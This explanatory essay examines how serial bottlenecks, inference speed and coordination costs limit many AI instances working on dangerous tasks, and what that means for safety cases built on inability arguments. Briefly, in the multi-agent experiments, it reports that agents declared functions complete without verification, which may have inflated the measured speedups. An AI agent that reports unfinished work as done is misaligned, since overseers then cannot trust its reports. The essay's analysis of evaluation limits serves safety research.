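# Serial bottlenecks and Amdahl's law: what limits many AI workers on dangerous tasks

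## What Amdahl's law says and what it leaves out

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering for the most that extra processors can speed up a job when part of the job has to run in order. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made the argument behind it in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, a paper against machines that join many processors. The law now also comes up in an AI safety dispute over whether many copies of an AI model could do harm that one copy could not.

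Before AI companies release a model, they test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. These tests usually run one instance (one running copy of the model) or a few, but far more can run outside the test. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents (instances that use tools and act over many steps towards a goal) were working at any one time on the main internal platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, supposed that the hardware used to train a powerful model could later run millions of instances of it, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. He started from the same supposition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on risks.

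So a reassuring test of one instance does not show what thousands could do. A common reply is that dangerous work contains serial bottlenecks, stretches that a thousand instances finish no sooner than one. Amodei himself makes a version of this argument. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, experiments often have to follow one another, and a major project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce. If that is right, it could serve as a premise in an inability argument, an argument that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. How strongly the premise supports that argument depends on which parts of the work can't be divided among instances, and how much of the work they make up.

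### Deriving the limit

Take a job that one worker finishes in T(1) hours. Of these, S hours are serial, which means that extra workers cannot shorten them. The remaining P hours divide evenly among however many workers there are. With N workers the completion time, from start to finish, is

T(N) = S + P/N

The speedup is the original completion time divided by the new one:

Speedup = T(1)/T(N) = (S + P)/(S + P/N)

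Now divide top and bottom by T(1), and write s for S/T(1). This s is the serial fraction, the share of the job's original duration that extra workers cannot shorten. The result is the usual form of Amdahl's law:

Speedup = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the term (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup creeps up towards 1/s without ever reaching it.

Suppose a task takes one worker 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are serial.

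| Workers | Completion time (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10.09 | 9.9 |

Suppose a task takes one worker 100 hours, and ten of those hours are work that can't be divided. Adding nine workers saves 81 hours, but adding another 990 saves less than nine more. With 1,000 workers, each does about five minutes of the divisible work, and at least 999 of them have nothing to do for the other ten hours. The task always takes at least those ten hours, so adding workers can't make it more than ten times faster.

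The formula is very sensitive to s when s is small and N is large, which is the case that matters for thousands of AI instances. With 1,000 workers, a serial fraction of 1 percent allows a speedup of 91, while 2 percent allows 48. An error of one percentage point can therefore nearly halve the predicted speedup, and few people could claim to know the serial fraction of a research project that closely.

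Amdahl's paper has one figure and no equations. He reasoned from statistics on the programs of his day. About 40 percent of the instructions they executed were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, and that share had hardly changed in ten years. This work looked sequential to him. He thought a special-purpose machine might cut it by a factor of two, but very probably not by a factor of three. That leaves a serial fraction somewhere between 13 and 20 percent, which limits the speedup to five to seven times the speed of a single processor. He argued that engineers waste effort on parallel capacity unless they also raise sequential speed by nearly as much. Likewise, when AI workers have to think through a chain of steps, using a faster instance speeds up the work but adding a second instance does not.

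### Gustafson's reply

For two decades engineers treated the ceiling as a reason to doubt large parallel machines. In 1986 Alan Karp, also of IBM, offered $100 to anyone who could design a practical program that ran more than 200 times faster on a parallel processor than on a single one. Denning (1988) pointed out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that choosing 200 amounts to assuming that practical programs are at least half a percent serial.

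Two years later Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid flow, and he gave their serial fractions as 0.4 to 0.8 percent. For those fractions, Amdahl's formula gives maximum speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors.

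Gustafson's explanation was that Amdahl's formula fixes the wrong thing. It assumes that the job stays the same size while the machine grows. Outside academic research, he wrote, hardly anyone works that way. Scientists with a bigger machine choose a finer grid or more time steps, until the program again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. The divisible part of the work grows with the number of processors, while loading the program and reading data in and out take about as long as before. He therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would have needed for the enlarged job. Write s′ for the serial share of the time on the parallel machine. His formula, which he credited to his Sandia colleague E. Barsis, is

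Scaled speedup = N + (1 − N)s′

When it is applied to the 100-hour task, a thousand workers again spend 100 hours, 10 of them on the serial part, but each now spends a full 90 hours on the divisible part. Together they do 90,010 hours' worth of work, which would take one worker more than ten years. The scaled speedup is 900, but the original task still takes 10.09 hours.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argued that the two formulas are mathematically identical and that the dispute between them was a misunderstanding. The example supports his argument. Ten workers finish the original task in 19 hours, of which 10 hours, or 52.6 percent, are serial. Gustafson's formula gives 10 − 9 × 0.526 = 5.3, which matches the speedup in the table. The formulas define the serial fraction differently. Amdahl's s is the serial share of the time one worker would take, while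 Gustafson's s′ is the serial share of the time the whole team takes. Gustafson's 0.4 and 0.8 percent reproduce his measured speedups only if they are read as s′. The corresponding values of s are a few millionths, because the serial part was tiny compared with the enlarged job.

Amdahl's law applies when someone wants one particular result and asks how soon they can get it. Gustafson's law applies when the time is fixed, the question is how much work can be done in it, and the extra work can be divided among workers. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work needs, applies Gustafson's reasoning to AI agents, which people can use to take on more routine problems in the same time instead of solving a fixed problem faster.

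Each description fits only some dangerous work. A group that needs one working device has a fixed job, and doing twice as much design work does not produce the device in half the time. A group that would accept a flaw in any one of a thousand programs has a job that grows with the number of searchers. Scaled speedup counts hours of work regardless of their value. This matters more for such cases than it did at Sandia, because a finer grid usually improves a simulation, while a thousandth opinion on the same question may not improve the answer.

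### Completion time and throughput

Completion time is how long one project takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of projects finished per unit of time. A hundred teams working in parallel may finish a hundred projects in the time one team takes to finish one. This raises throughput a hundredfold but leaves the completion time of each project unchanged.

A serial bottleneck limits only how quickly a task can be completed. Amodei relies on this when he turns from the limits on biology to its prospects. He guesses that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives most of the field's progress, and that the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers. He grants that some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, but says that many, perhaps most, are independent, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. The millions of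 AI instances he describes can also work on unrelated tasks or collaborate on a single one.

Throughput can even bring forward the first success when projects often fail. Suppose a project takes a year, cannot go faster, and succeeds one time in twenty. A single team that keeps trying will need twenty years on average, while a hundred independent teams have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success within the first year. Each attempt still takes a year, but making the attempts at the same time saves about nineteen years on average. A hundred copies of one model may not be independent, however, since they may all make the same mistake.

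### Four limits that go by one name

People use "serial bottleneck" for almost anything that keeps a large team from being proportionally faster than a small one. At least four different things have that effect.

One is dependence between steps. In a treasure hunt, each clue gives the location of the next, so a hundred players following the trail reach the chest no sooner than one player would, although a faster runner would get there sooner.

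Fixed outside waiting, by contrast, takes the same time however fast or numerous the workers are. Bread dough takes two hours to rise whether the baker works quickly or slowly, alone or with help. The baker can set out forty loaves at once, which raises throughput, or look for a recipe that needs less time. A new recipe can shorten the wait because the serial fraction is a property of the method, not the goal. Amodei makes the same point about science, where constraints that are fixed in the short run may give way later when someone finds a different kind of experiment.

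Dependence and outside waiting both belong in S, the serial term in Amdahl's law, which does not change with N. They therefore set a minimum completion time.

Coordination cost, the time and effort that go into dividing, communicating, checking and merging shared work, sets no such floor but grows with the number of workers, N. Amdahl's formula has no term for it, although Amdahl knew the problem well. He estimated that two processors with a shared memory would deliver about 1.8 times the performance of one, because they would interfere with each other. Suppose each worker adds 36 seconds of coordination to the completion time of the 100-hour task, which becomes 10 + 90/N + 0.01N hours. The time is shortest with about 95 workers, at 11.9 hours. With 1,000 workers it is 20.1 hours, which is worse than with ten. Amdahl's law therefore gives an upper bound on a team's speedup. *Language Model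 Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that the measured speedup of teams of AI agents stayed well below this bound, even on tasks that divide cleanly. Better organisation can lower coordination cost, so any measurement of it depends on today's tools as much as on the task.

Amdahl's law also leaves out diminishing returns to search. When someone loses their keys in a small flat, a second searcher helps a lot, but the fiftieth opens drawers that others have already emptied. This happens even though the searchers don't have to wait for each other or coordinate. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) observes that two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one, so research that repeats other research is mostly worthless. Copies of one model are especially prone to this at present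 because their biases are so alike. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have done.

Writers do not always distinguish serial dependence, coordination overhead and slow physical processes. Trammell separates the serial depth of experiments from the need to coordinate the researchers. Amodei, however, puts slow-growing cells and experiments that build on one another under the single heading "speed of the outside world", even though faster thinking could shorten the gaps between experiments but could not make cells grow faster. Amdahl described a typical program as 25 percent data management, with a further 10 percent of operations "forced to be sequential". When an engineering society reprinted his paper in 2007, the caption under the redrawn figure wrongly described that 10 percent as the overhead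 of coordination between processors. Even a perfect machine, with no coordination overhead, would still have to run the sequential operations one after another.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a harder case. It reports that the company's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, most of it written by Claude, and that human review of the code has become a new bottleneck, which it calls a signature of Amdahl's law. In one sense it is, because adding more agents to write code doesn't shorten the review. But review is serial only with respect to those agents. Different people can review different changes at the same time, so the delay comes from a shortage of reviewers, and it grows as the agents write more code. Anthropic could hire more reviewers or have Claude do more of the reviewing. An automated Claude reviewer already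 reads proposed changes before they merge.

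## Reasoning that must be done in order, and how fast models can do it

Several people can share a backlog of code reviews, but not a proof in which every line uses the line above. A second mathematician cannot start on line 40 until the first has finished line 39. Write r(k) for the result of step k. In a dependent reasoning chain,

r(k) = f(r(k − 1))

where f stands for the work that each step requires. As in the treasure hunt, a thousand instances finish such a chain no sooner than one.

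The other 999 instances can each attempt the whole chain independently and at the same time, and someone can then keep the best answer. This makes it more likely that at least one attempt reaches the end without a mistake, but it helps much less as chains get longer. Suppose an instance gets each step right nine times in ten, and a single wrong step ruins the result. A chain of ten steps then needs about three attempts on average, fifty steps need about 190, and a hundred steps need more than 37,000. A single instance that could check each step and repeat the bad ones would get through the hundred steps with about eleven repeats.

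### Problems that seem to resist splitting

A task may look sequential only because people usually do it that way. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, take sorting as an example. The obvious way to sort a list with many processors is to give each one a part of the list and merge the sorted parts afterwards. A single processor does the last merge and has to run through every item, so extra processors soon stop helping. A faster method gives each pair of items its own processor. The processors compare all the pairs at once and then count, for every item, how many others it exceeds, by adding the results in pairs, then pairs of pairs. For a million items, the counting takes about twenty rounds, but the method needs a trillion processors.

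Sorting belongs to a class of problems called NC. NC contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a power of the size. The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of the size. Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor can do the work of many in turn, but nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC.

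The problems in P least likely to have fast parallel methods are the P-complete ones. A problem in P is P-complete if a parallel computer can quickly translate every other problem in P into it, so a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would give one for all of P. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of logic gates when each input is set to 0 or 1. Each gate needs the outputs of the gates that feed it, and nobody has found a general way to avoid working through them in order.

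Greenlaw and colleagues write that a P-complete problem is "probably" inherently sequential because the claim rests on the conjecture that NC differs from P. Most specialists believe this conjecture, but no one has proved it. Part of the case for it is that algorithm designers have looked for fast parallel methods for these problems and failed to find them.

Even if the conjecture is true, it limits a real project less than the phrase "inherently sequential" suggests. It rules out savings as large as those in the sorting example, but a million steps might still be reduced to a thousand. It also applies to the hardest cases of a problem, and a project may only need to solve an easy one. Finally, it applies to exact answers, and an approximate answer may be enough. Greenlaw and colleagues describe an engineer who cannot find a fast parallel version of a company's design program, and who can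 use P-completeness to suggest that the boss relax the design problem instead. Anyone who needs a working design rather than the best one may be able to do the same.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to machine learning. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision making, requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. In an easy Sudoku, for example, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. Extra solvers would therefore speed up work on a stack of easy puzzles but not on a single hard one, even if both took the same total work.

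Liu and colleagues define a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside TC, a class of problems that relatively shallow circuits can solve. TC contains the same problems as NC, so the definition needs the same unproved conjecture, which they state as an assumption. They propose that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: cellular automata (grids of cells that follow a fixed update rule), the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions, and mathematical question answering.

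The support for these four is uneven. The cellular automaton Rule 110 has only eight simple rules, but it can carry out any computation a computer can, so a general shortcut to its later rows would be a shortcut for computation in general. The argument for mathematics is closer to an analogy. A school word problem can be drawn as a graph in which each quantity depends on earlier ones, and this graph resembles the circuit value problem. That makes it plausible that some very long word problems are inherently serial, but it gives little reason to think the same of the ones people need to solve. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may cover most practical cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

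They point out that most language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, so a model can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence each time it produces a token. A model gets past this limit by writing out its intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, so that each new token can build on the earlier ones. If a problem must be solved in many sequential steps, the model has to write a long chain, and other instances cannot write the later parts in advance.

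Liu and colleagues draw on earlier experiments and report no new ones. In work by Aggarwal and Welleck, for example, longer reasoning chains scored higher on four mathematics benchmarks than majority votes among shorter chains that used the same number of tokens in total.

### Longer reasoning against more attempts

Several other experiments compare longer chains of reasoning with parallel attempts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple version of each. To lengthen a chain, the researchers stopped the model from ending its reasoning and added the word "Wait", up to six times. For the parallel attempts, they had one model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.

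In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared reasoning chains that build on earlier attempts with independent chains whose answers are put to a majority vote. They tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks, with equal tokens and compute for both methods. The chains that built on earlier attempts did better in 95.6 percent of configurations, and the largest gain in accuracy was 46.7 percent.

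Sequential reasoning has a clear advantage over parallel sampling in tasks with many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested whether a model could carry out long procedures without error. The researchers had Google's Gemma 3 model either reason before answering at each turn or vote among several quick answers, using the same number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly, far less than reasoning did. They contrast this with mathematics and common-sense questions, where earlier work had found parallel sampling highly competitive.

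*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), by contrast, found that with a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel chains were about 22 percent more accurate than a single chain repeatedly extended with instructions to think more, and about 47 percent more accurate than a single chain forced to a set length. Extending a chain sometimes lowered accuracy. These results may be compatible with the others. A procedure with a hundred steps needs a long chain, but a model that has already reached the right answer gains nothing from being told to keep thinking, and may switch to a wrong one.

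All these comparisons hold the amount of computation fixed, but someone with thousands of instances isn't quite in that situation. Sixteen parallel chains of 1,000 tokens use as many tokens as one chain of 16,000 but finish in a sixteenth of the time, so someone in a hurry might accept the less efficient parallel method. With plenty of hardware, they could also run far more attempts than an equal budget allows. But according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more computation, so results level off under practical budgets.

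How people choose among the answers matters too. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time. Taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. But if a quick, reliable test can identify the right answer, twenty independent attempts have a 99.9 percent chance of finding it. A majority vote therefore understates what parallel attempts can achieve on problems whose answers are easy to check.

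But checking answers costs money. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons because few include the cost of selecting or verifying answers in the same budget, and most count tokens, samples or arithmetic operations instead of money. Its test covers 350 tasks and gives each method one, two or four times the budget of a single answer. This measures value for money better, but the budgets are still far smaller than thousands of attempts would require.

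### What limits the speed of one chain

A chain of reasoning that can't be split among workers can still run faster. A language model normally produces one token at a time, so a chain takes roughly the number of tokens times the time per token. For each token, the chips read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory, do arithmetic with them and exchange partial results.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how these parts add up. For example, Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which occupy 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes per second. If one H100 could hold the whole model, reading the weights would take 42 milliseconds per token, which allows about 24 tokens per second.

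Spreading the weights over G chips divides the reading time by G. But the chips must combine their results four times in each of the model's 80 layers, and this takes longer when more chips take part. With Erdil's simplest assumptions, the time per token in milliseconds is

t(G) = 42.4/G + 0.64(√G − 1)

| Chips | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 155 |
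| 26 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 100 | 6.2 | 162 |

The model runs fastest on about 26 H100s. Beyond that, communication between chips adds more time than the extra chips save, just as coordination did for the 100-hour task with too many workers. Even a buyer who doesn't care about cost can't make this model arbitrarily fast by adding chips.

Erdil's rule of thumb for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, is that speed falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at about half the speed. Doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by 20 percent or less, because the chips still have to communicate with each other. Groq's specialised chips had about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but the service that used them was only two to three times as fast as the fastest Nvidia-based service.

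Models also write more slowly as a chain of reasoning gets longer, because they must read a stored record of earlier tokens each time they write a new one. For Mistral Large 2, Erdil puts this record at 36 gigabytes after 100,000 tokens, compared with 244 gigabytes for the model's weights. The chips can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, but each user has a separate record. With more than seven users in a batch, each with a record that size, reading the records takes longer than reading the weights.

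Speculative decoding is one way to generate text faster. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and continues. The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself, so quality does not drop.

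The gain is limited because each drafted token depends on the ones before it, so when the large model rejects one, the rest of the draft is discarded. If the large model accepts each token with 80 percent probability, a five-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. By Erdil's formula, even an endless draft would yield only five. At that acceptance rate, he estimates that Llama 3 70B would run 66 percent faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast, for about the same cost per token.

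Diffusion models, a more radical alternative, refine many tokens together over several rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding rounds does not enable such a model to solve inherently serial problems. It might generate ordinary text quickly but still be unable to replace a long chain of thought.

With a fixed stock of chips, there is also a trade-off between the number of instances and their speed. In Erdil's full model, eight H100s can serve 58 users of Llama 3.1 405B at once, at 61 tokens per second each. Six such groups, or 48 chips, can serve 348 users at that speed. The same 48 chips can instead serve a single user at 122 tokens per second, which is the extreme end of the trade-off.

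### Speeds and prices in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the September model's standard speed as 45 to 49 tokens per second. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens, and twice that for Fast mode, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* page. Vercel, which routes requests to many models, lists 84 tokens per second on its *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page and 47 for the standard service on its *GPT-6 Astra* page, so customers pay twice as much for about 1.8 times the speed.

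Specialised chips give much larger speedups. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens per second, up to fourteen times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed for the same model. Ultrafast uses chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer with very fast on-chip memory. It began as a limited preview for selected customers, and the announcement gave no price.

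Smaller models can run faster still. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports more than 1,000 tokens per second for a smaller coding model, and SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (August 2025) reports about 3,000 tokens per second for an open model with 120 billion weights.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Price or limitation |
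|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–49 | $50 per million output tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast | 84 | $100 per million output tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | limited preview, no announced price |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | smaller model |
| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras | about 3,000 | 120 billion weights |

Anthropic charged a steeper premium for speed. In February 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) noted that a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as 2.5 times faster, cost six times the normal price, or $150 per million output tokens. That may be poor value for a company running thousands of ordinary tasks, but it shortens a single long chain of steps that must be done in order, which extra instances cannot do.

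OpenAI says Ultrafast is the same model with no loss of intelligence, but its announcement gives no benchmark scores comparing the two services. Users can also save time by having a model think less, but this measurably reduces its capability. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 19.2 minutes per task at its highest effort setting and scored 57 on a combined index of capability. Two settings lower, it took 8 minutes and scored 55. At the lowest setting, it took 3.1 minutes and scored 43.

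Tokens per second are only a rough guide to completion time, because models write different numbers of tokens for the same task. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast through the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. Cerebras says Ultrafast produced tokens eleven times as fast as Fable 5, but it finished the test only seven times as fast.

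### Sixty hours of reasoning and forty of waiting

Suppose a task takes 100 hours. The model spends 60 of them on a single chain of reasoning and 40 waiting for something outside it, such as a delivery or a machine that runs at its own pace. Extra instances don't shorten either part. But if inference becomes v times as fast, the completion time in hours is

T(v) = 60/v + 40

The task takes 46 hours at ten times the speed and 40 hours at unlimited speed. The formula is Amdahl's law with the speed of one worker in place of the number of workers. The task can therefore take less than 100 hours even though a thousand copies of the model would finish no sooner than one.

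The first increases in speed save the most time. A fast mode at 2.5 times the speed cuts the task to 64 hours, and fourteen times the speed cuts it to about 44. Some forecasts of AI research assume AI researchers that run 30 or 50 times faster than people, but even a fiftyfold speedup would leave this task at 41.2 hours, almost all of it spent waiting.

It can be hard to tell from a researcher's waiting time which hours faster inference would shorten. OpenAI writes that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that it expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day. If a training run takes up the night, those hours belong with the 40, but if writing tokens takes up most of it, they belong with the 60 that faster inference shortens.

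Extra instances can sometimes plan ahead during the wait for a test result. If a test has three likely results, three instances can each plan the next step for one of them before the result arrives. This is speculative decoding on a larger scale, and it works only when there are few likely results. It lets some of the 60 hours of reasoning happen during the 40 hours of waiting, but it can't bring the total below 40 hours.

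Faster inference therefore weakens the claim that a model is too slow for a task because its reasoning has to happen in order. That claim holds only at a given speed, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced a service that runs a leading model up to fourteen times as fast as its standard service. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting) that relied on this claim would need an expiry date. Claims that a model will be slowed by waiting for something outside it hold up better, provided that the wait really is outside the model and no quicker method avoids it. Speed alone also doesn't enable a model to finish a chain of reasoning that it cannot follow correctly, because a model that always makes the same mistake at step 30 will still make it when run faster.

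## What happens when several AI agents share one task

Faster inference shortens work that only one instance can do at a time. Other parts of a project can be divided among several agents to save time. But the agents then have to coordinate, and the time this takes, unlike the time serial work takes, grows with the size of the team. At some point, adding another agent adds more coordination time than it saves.

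### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. When the project ran late, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he generalized from the experience in what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He also called the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

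One reason for Brooks's law is that the people doing the work have to spend time teaching the project to new programmers. Another is that larger teams have more communication to manage. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 10 pairs for five people and 1,225 for fifty. The law is about projects that are already late. People who join early, or who take on a module with few connections to the rest, can still save time.

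Training should matter much less for AI agents, because a new instance can start with a copy of everything another instance has read. Communication is harder to avoid. Two copies have the same knowledge at first, but once each begins changing its own part of the work, its knowledge of the other part goes out of date.

### When extra workers slow the job down

The computer performance analyst Neil Gunther added this kind of cost to Amdahl's law. He first published his formula in 1993 as the "super serial" model, because he saw it as an extension of the serial fraction, according to Performance Dynamics' *How to Quantify Scalability*. Wide Awake Developers (2018), a software blog, traces the formula to performance measurements on many machines. Its present name is the Universal Scalability Law:

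Speedup = N/(1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1))

Here σ stands for contention, the time workers lose waiting for something that only one can use at a time, and κ stands for the time they lose keeping their versions of shared information consistent. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with σ as the serial fraction.

The effect of κ is easier to see in the completion time:

T(N)/T(1) = σ + (1 − σ)/N + κ(N − 1)

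As the team grows, the middle term shrinks and the last term grows. The job takes the least time when N is about √((1 − σ)/κ), and adding more workers slows it down. The earlier 100-hour task, with 36 seconds of coordination per worker, follows this formula almost exactly, with σ = 0.1 and κ = 0.0001. Suppose instead that each extra worker adds a full hour of coordination, so κ = 0.01.

| Workers | Speedup by Amdahl's law | Speedup with coordination | Completion time with coordination (hours) |
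|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 28 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 60.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 109.9 |

The best team has nine or ten workers, and a team of 100 takes longer than one worker alone. Cutting the coordination time each worker adds by a factor of 100, from an hour to 36 seconds, raises the best team size only tenfold, to about 95. For the best team size to be 1,000, each worker would have to add no more than about a third of a second.

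The formula does not give a value of κ for AI agents. Engineers usually estimate σ and κ by fitting the curve to measurements, so we need to look at how teams of agents perform in practice.

### Twenty functions and up to five agents

The most direct test is *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Princeton, MIT and Cambridge, led by Elizabeth Mieczkowski. They built teams of one to five identical agents from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had to write a library of mathematical functions, a program to analyse sales data, or a graphics library. Every job consisted of twenty small functions, each with its own file, full specification and tests.

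The researchers varied how many of the twenty functions formed a chain, with each function depending on the one before it. They then compared the measured speedup with the speedup predicted by Amdahl's formula, where p is the share of the work that can be divided.

| p | Functions in the chain | Independent functions | Amdahl's formula, five agents | Limit if the chain overlaps with other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
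| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The speedup on these jobs can in principle exceed the one given by Amdahl's formula, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. The formula assumes that everyone else waits while one worker does the serial part, but here one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote the independent functions. If all the functions take equally long, five agents can in principle reach the speedups in the last column.

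In the first experiment, the researchers decided in advance which agent would write which functions, and gave each chain to a single agent. As expected, teams gained most on the jobs with p = 0.9 and almost nothing on those with p = 0.2. But even at p = 0.9 the typical speedup was 2.19, significantly below what Amdahl's formula allows for teams of those sizes. The shortfall came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below the formula. The jobs and assignments were identical for every model, so how much a team gains from sharing a task depends on the model as well as on the task's structure.

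In the second experiment, the agents chose which functions to write and messaged each other about it. The median speedup across all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organising team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, rewrote files that a teammate had finished, and started functions before the ones they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to three decimal places and another to two. In another run, a Claude agent reported in thirteen consecutive rounds that it was still blocked.

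Larger teams sent more messages and used more tokens but were no faster. Even with assigned work, teams on the jobs with p = 0.2 used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast.

Self-organising teams did have one advantage, which was that a faster agent could take over unfinished work. With fixed assignments, a slow agent held up everyone who needed its results. The median wait for the slowest agent in a round was 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds without. Such waits get worse in large teams. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of stalling, a team of five will usually have no stalls, but a team of 1,000 will almost always have at least one. A team with instances to spare can give the same piece of work to several agents and use whichever result arrives first.

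The figure of 0.88 probably makes the self-organising teams look better than they were. In the second experiment only, the researchers repeated runs that reached the limit on rounds before finishing, with 91 repeats in all, and dropped those that kept failing. In both experiments, the agents declared when a function was complete and the system did not independently check that it passed its tests, so some of the measured speed may have come from unfinished work.

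### Success rates are a different measure

A team may also produce better or worse work than a single agent, regardless of whether it finishes sooner. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared how often single agents and teams succeeded when given the same total computation budget. It tested four kinds of team: agents that worked separately and had their answers joined at the end, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated as equals, and agents that had a coordinator but could also talk to each other. The tests used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest from GPT-5's generation. The tasks were financial analysis, web research, office tasks, software repairs, command-line tasks and crafting objects in Minecraft.

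On financial analysis, a single agent had a success rate of 34.9 percent, while teams under a coordinator reached 63.1 percent. On the Minecraft tasks, the rate fell from 56.8 percent for a single agent to 17 percent for teams whose agents worked separately, and every other kind of team also did worse than a single agent. Across all 260 combinations of model, design and task set, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

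Records of the runs suggest why. A financial question divides naturally, so one agent can read company filings while another follows news about regulation. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and then crafts the wall. One coordinator split this job, assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used tokens that a single agent would have spent on the task.

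These percentages don't measure speed. The financial teams may have taken longer than a single agent to reach their better answers, and the Minecraft teams might have failed quickly. Kim and colleagues also counted turns, the exchanges in which an agent reasons and responds. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, a team with a coordinator needed 27.7, and a team with both a coordinator and direct messages needed 44.3. But several agents can work through their turns at the same time, so six times as many turns don't necessarily take six times as long.

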